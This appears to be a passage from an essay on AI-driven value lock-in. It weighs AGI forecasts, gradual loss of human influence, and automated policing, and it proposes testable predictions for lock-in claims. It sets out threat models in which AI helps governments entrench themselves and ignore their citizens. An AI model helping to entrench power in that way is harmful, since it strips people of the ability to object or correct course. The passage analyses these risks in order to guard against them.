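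Lock-in through a gradual loss of human influence would be the least likely to finish before AGI arrives, because it depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do. Todd finds that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, even though its capabilities have beaten most forecasts. AGI could arrive while most people still have their jobs and votes, and they might then lose their influence much faster than Kulveit and colleagues describe.

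The shortest forecasts also mostly concern cognitive work. A government whose AI automated every office job in 2027 would still depend on human repair crews until it had enough capable robots. The period in which AI can do cognitive but not physical work might therefore only be starting.

Since the forecasts differ by more than twenty years, Mowshowitz advises against plans that work only if AGI arrives in 2027, or only if it doesn't. A law that prevents any one person from controlling all of a country's automated police could help in both cases. It would make lock-in with narrow AI harder and leave more people able to object when a government first tried to use AGI.

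### Keeping the claim testable

Widening the definition of lock-in makes it too easy to show that lock-in is a danger without AGI. Formation Research's basic definition is wide enough to include the Great Wall of China. If every durable custom or institution counted, lock-in would be certain and the term would not help people decide what to prevent. A claim that society's values have already become fixed without anyone noticing is no more useful, because its supporters could dismiss any later change as too small to matter.

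AGI forecasts can have the same fault. Lee criticises the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its past predictions, and counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, it judged two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Without a definition, nobody will be able to grade the AGI prediction in the same way.

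Researchers can test the early stages of a predicted lock-in, though not whether it would last a million years. They would have to specify the powerful actors, the values those actors will keep, and a date. For example, a forecaster might predict that by 2040, no government that automated most of its police in the 2020s will have changed its official ideology or lost power to a party that opposed it. A correct forecast would not prove that any of those governments could last forever, but frequent changes of this kind would be evidence against the claim that narrow AI preserves values.

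Each route would need its own test. If feedback from language models narrows people's values, people who use models trained on their own conversations should come to agree more over the years than similar people whose models learn from other sources. If automation makes governments ignore their citizens, public opinion should have less influence on policy in countries that rely more on taxes from AI companies. A forecaster who gave narrow AI a 3% chance of causing lock-in should lower that figure if leaders with extensive surveillance kept losing power to reformers as often as leaders without it.
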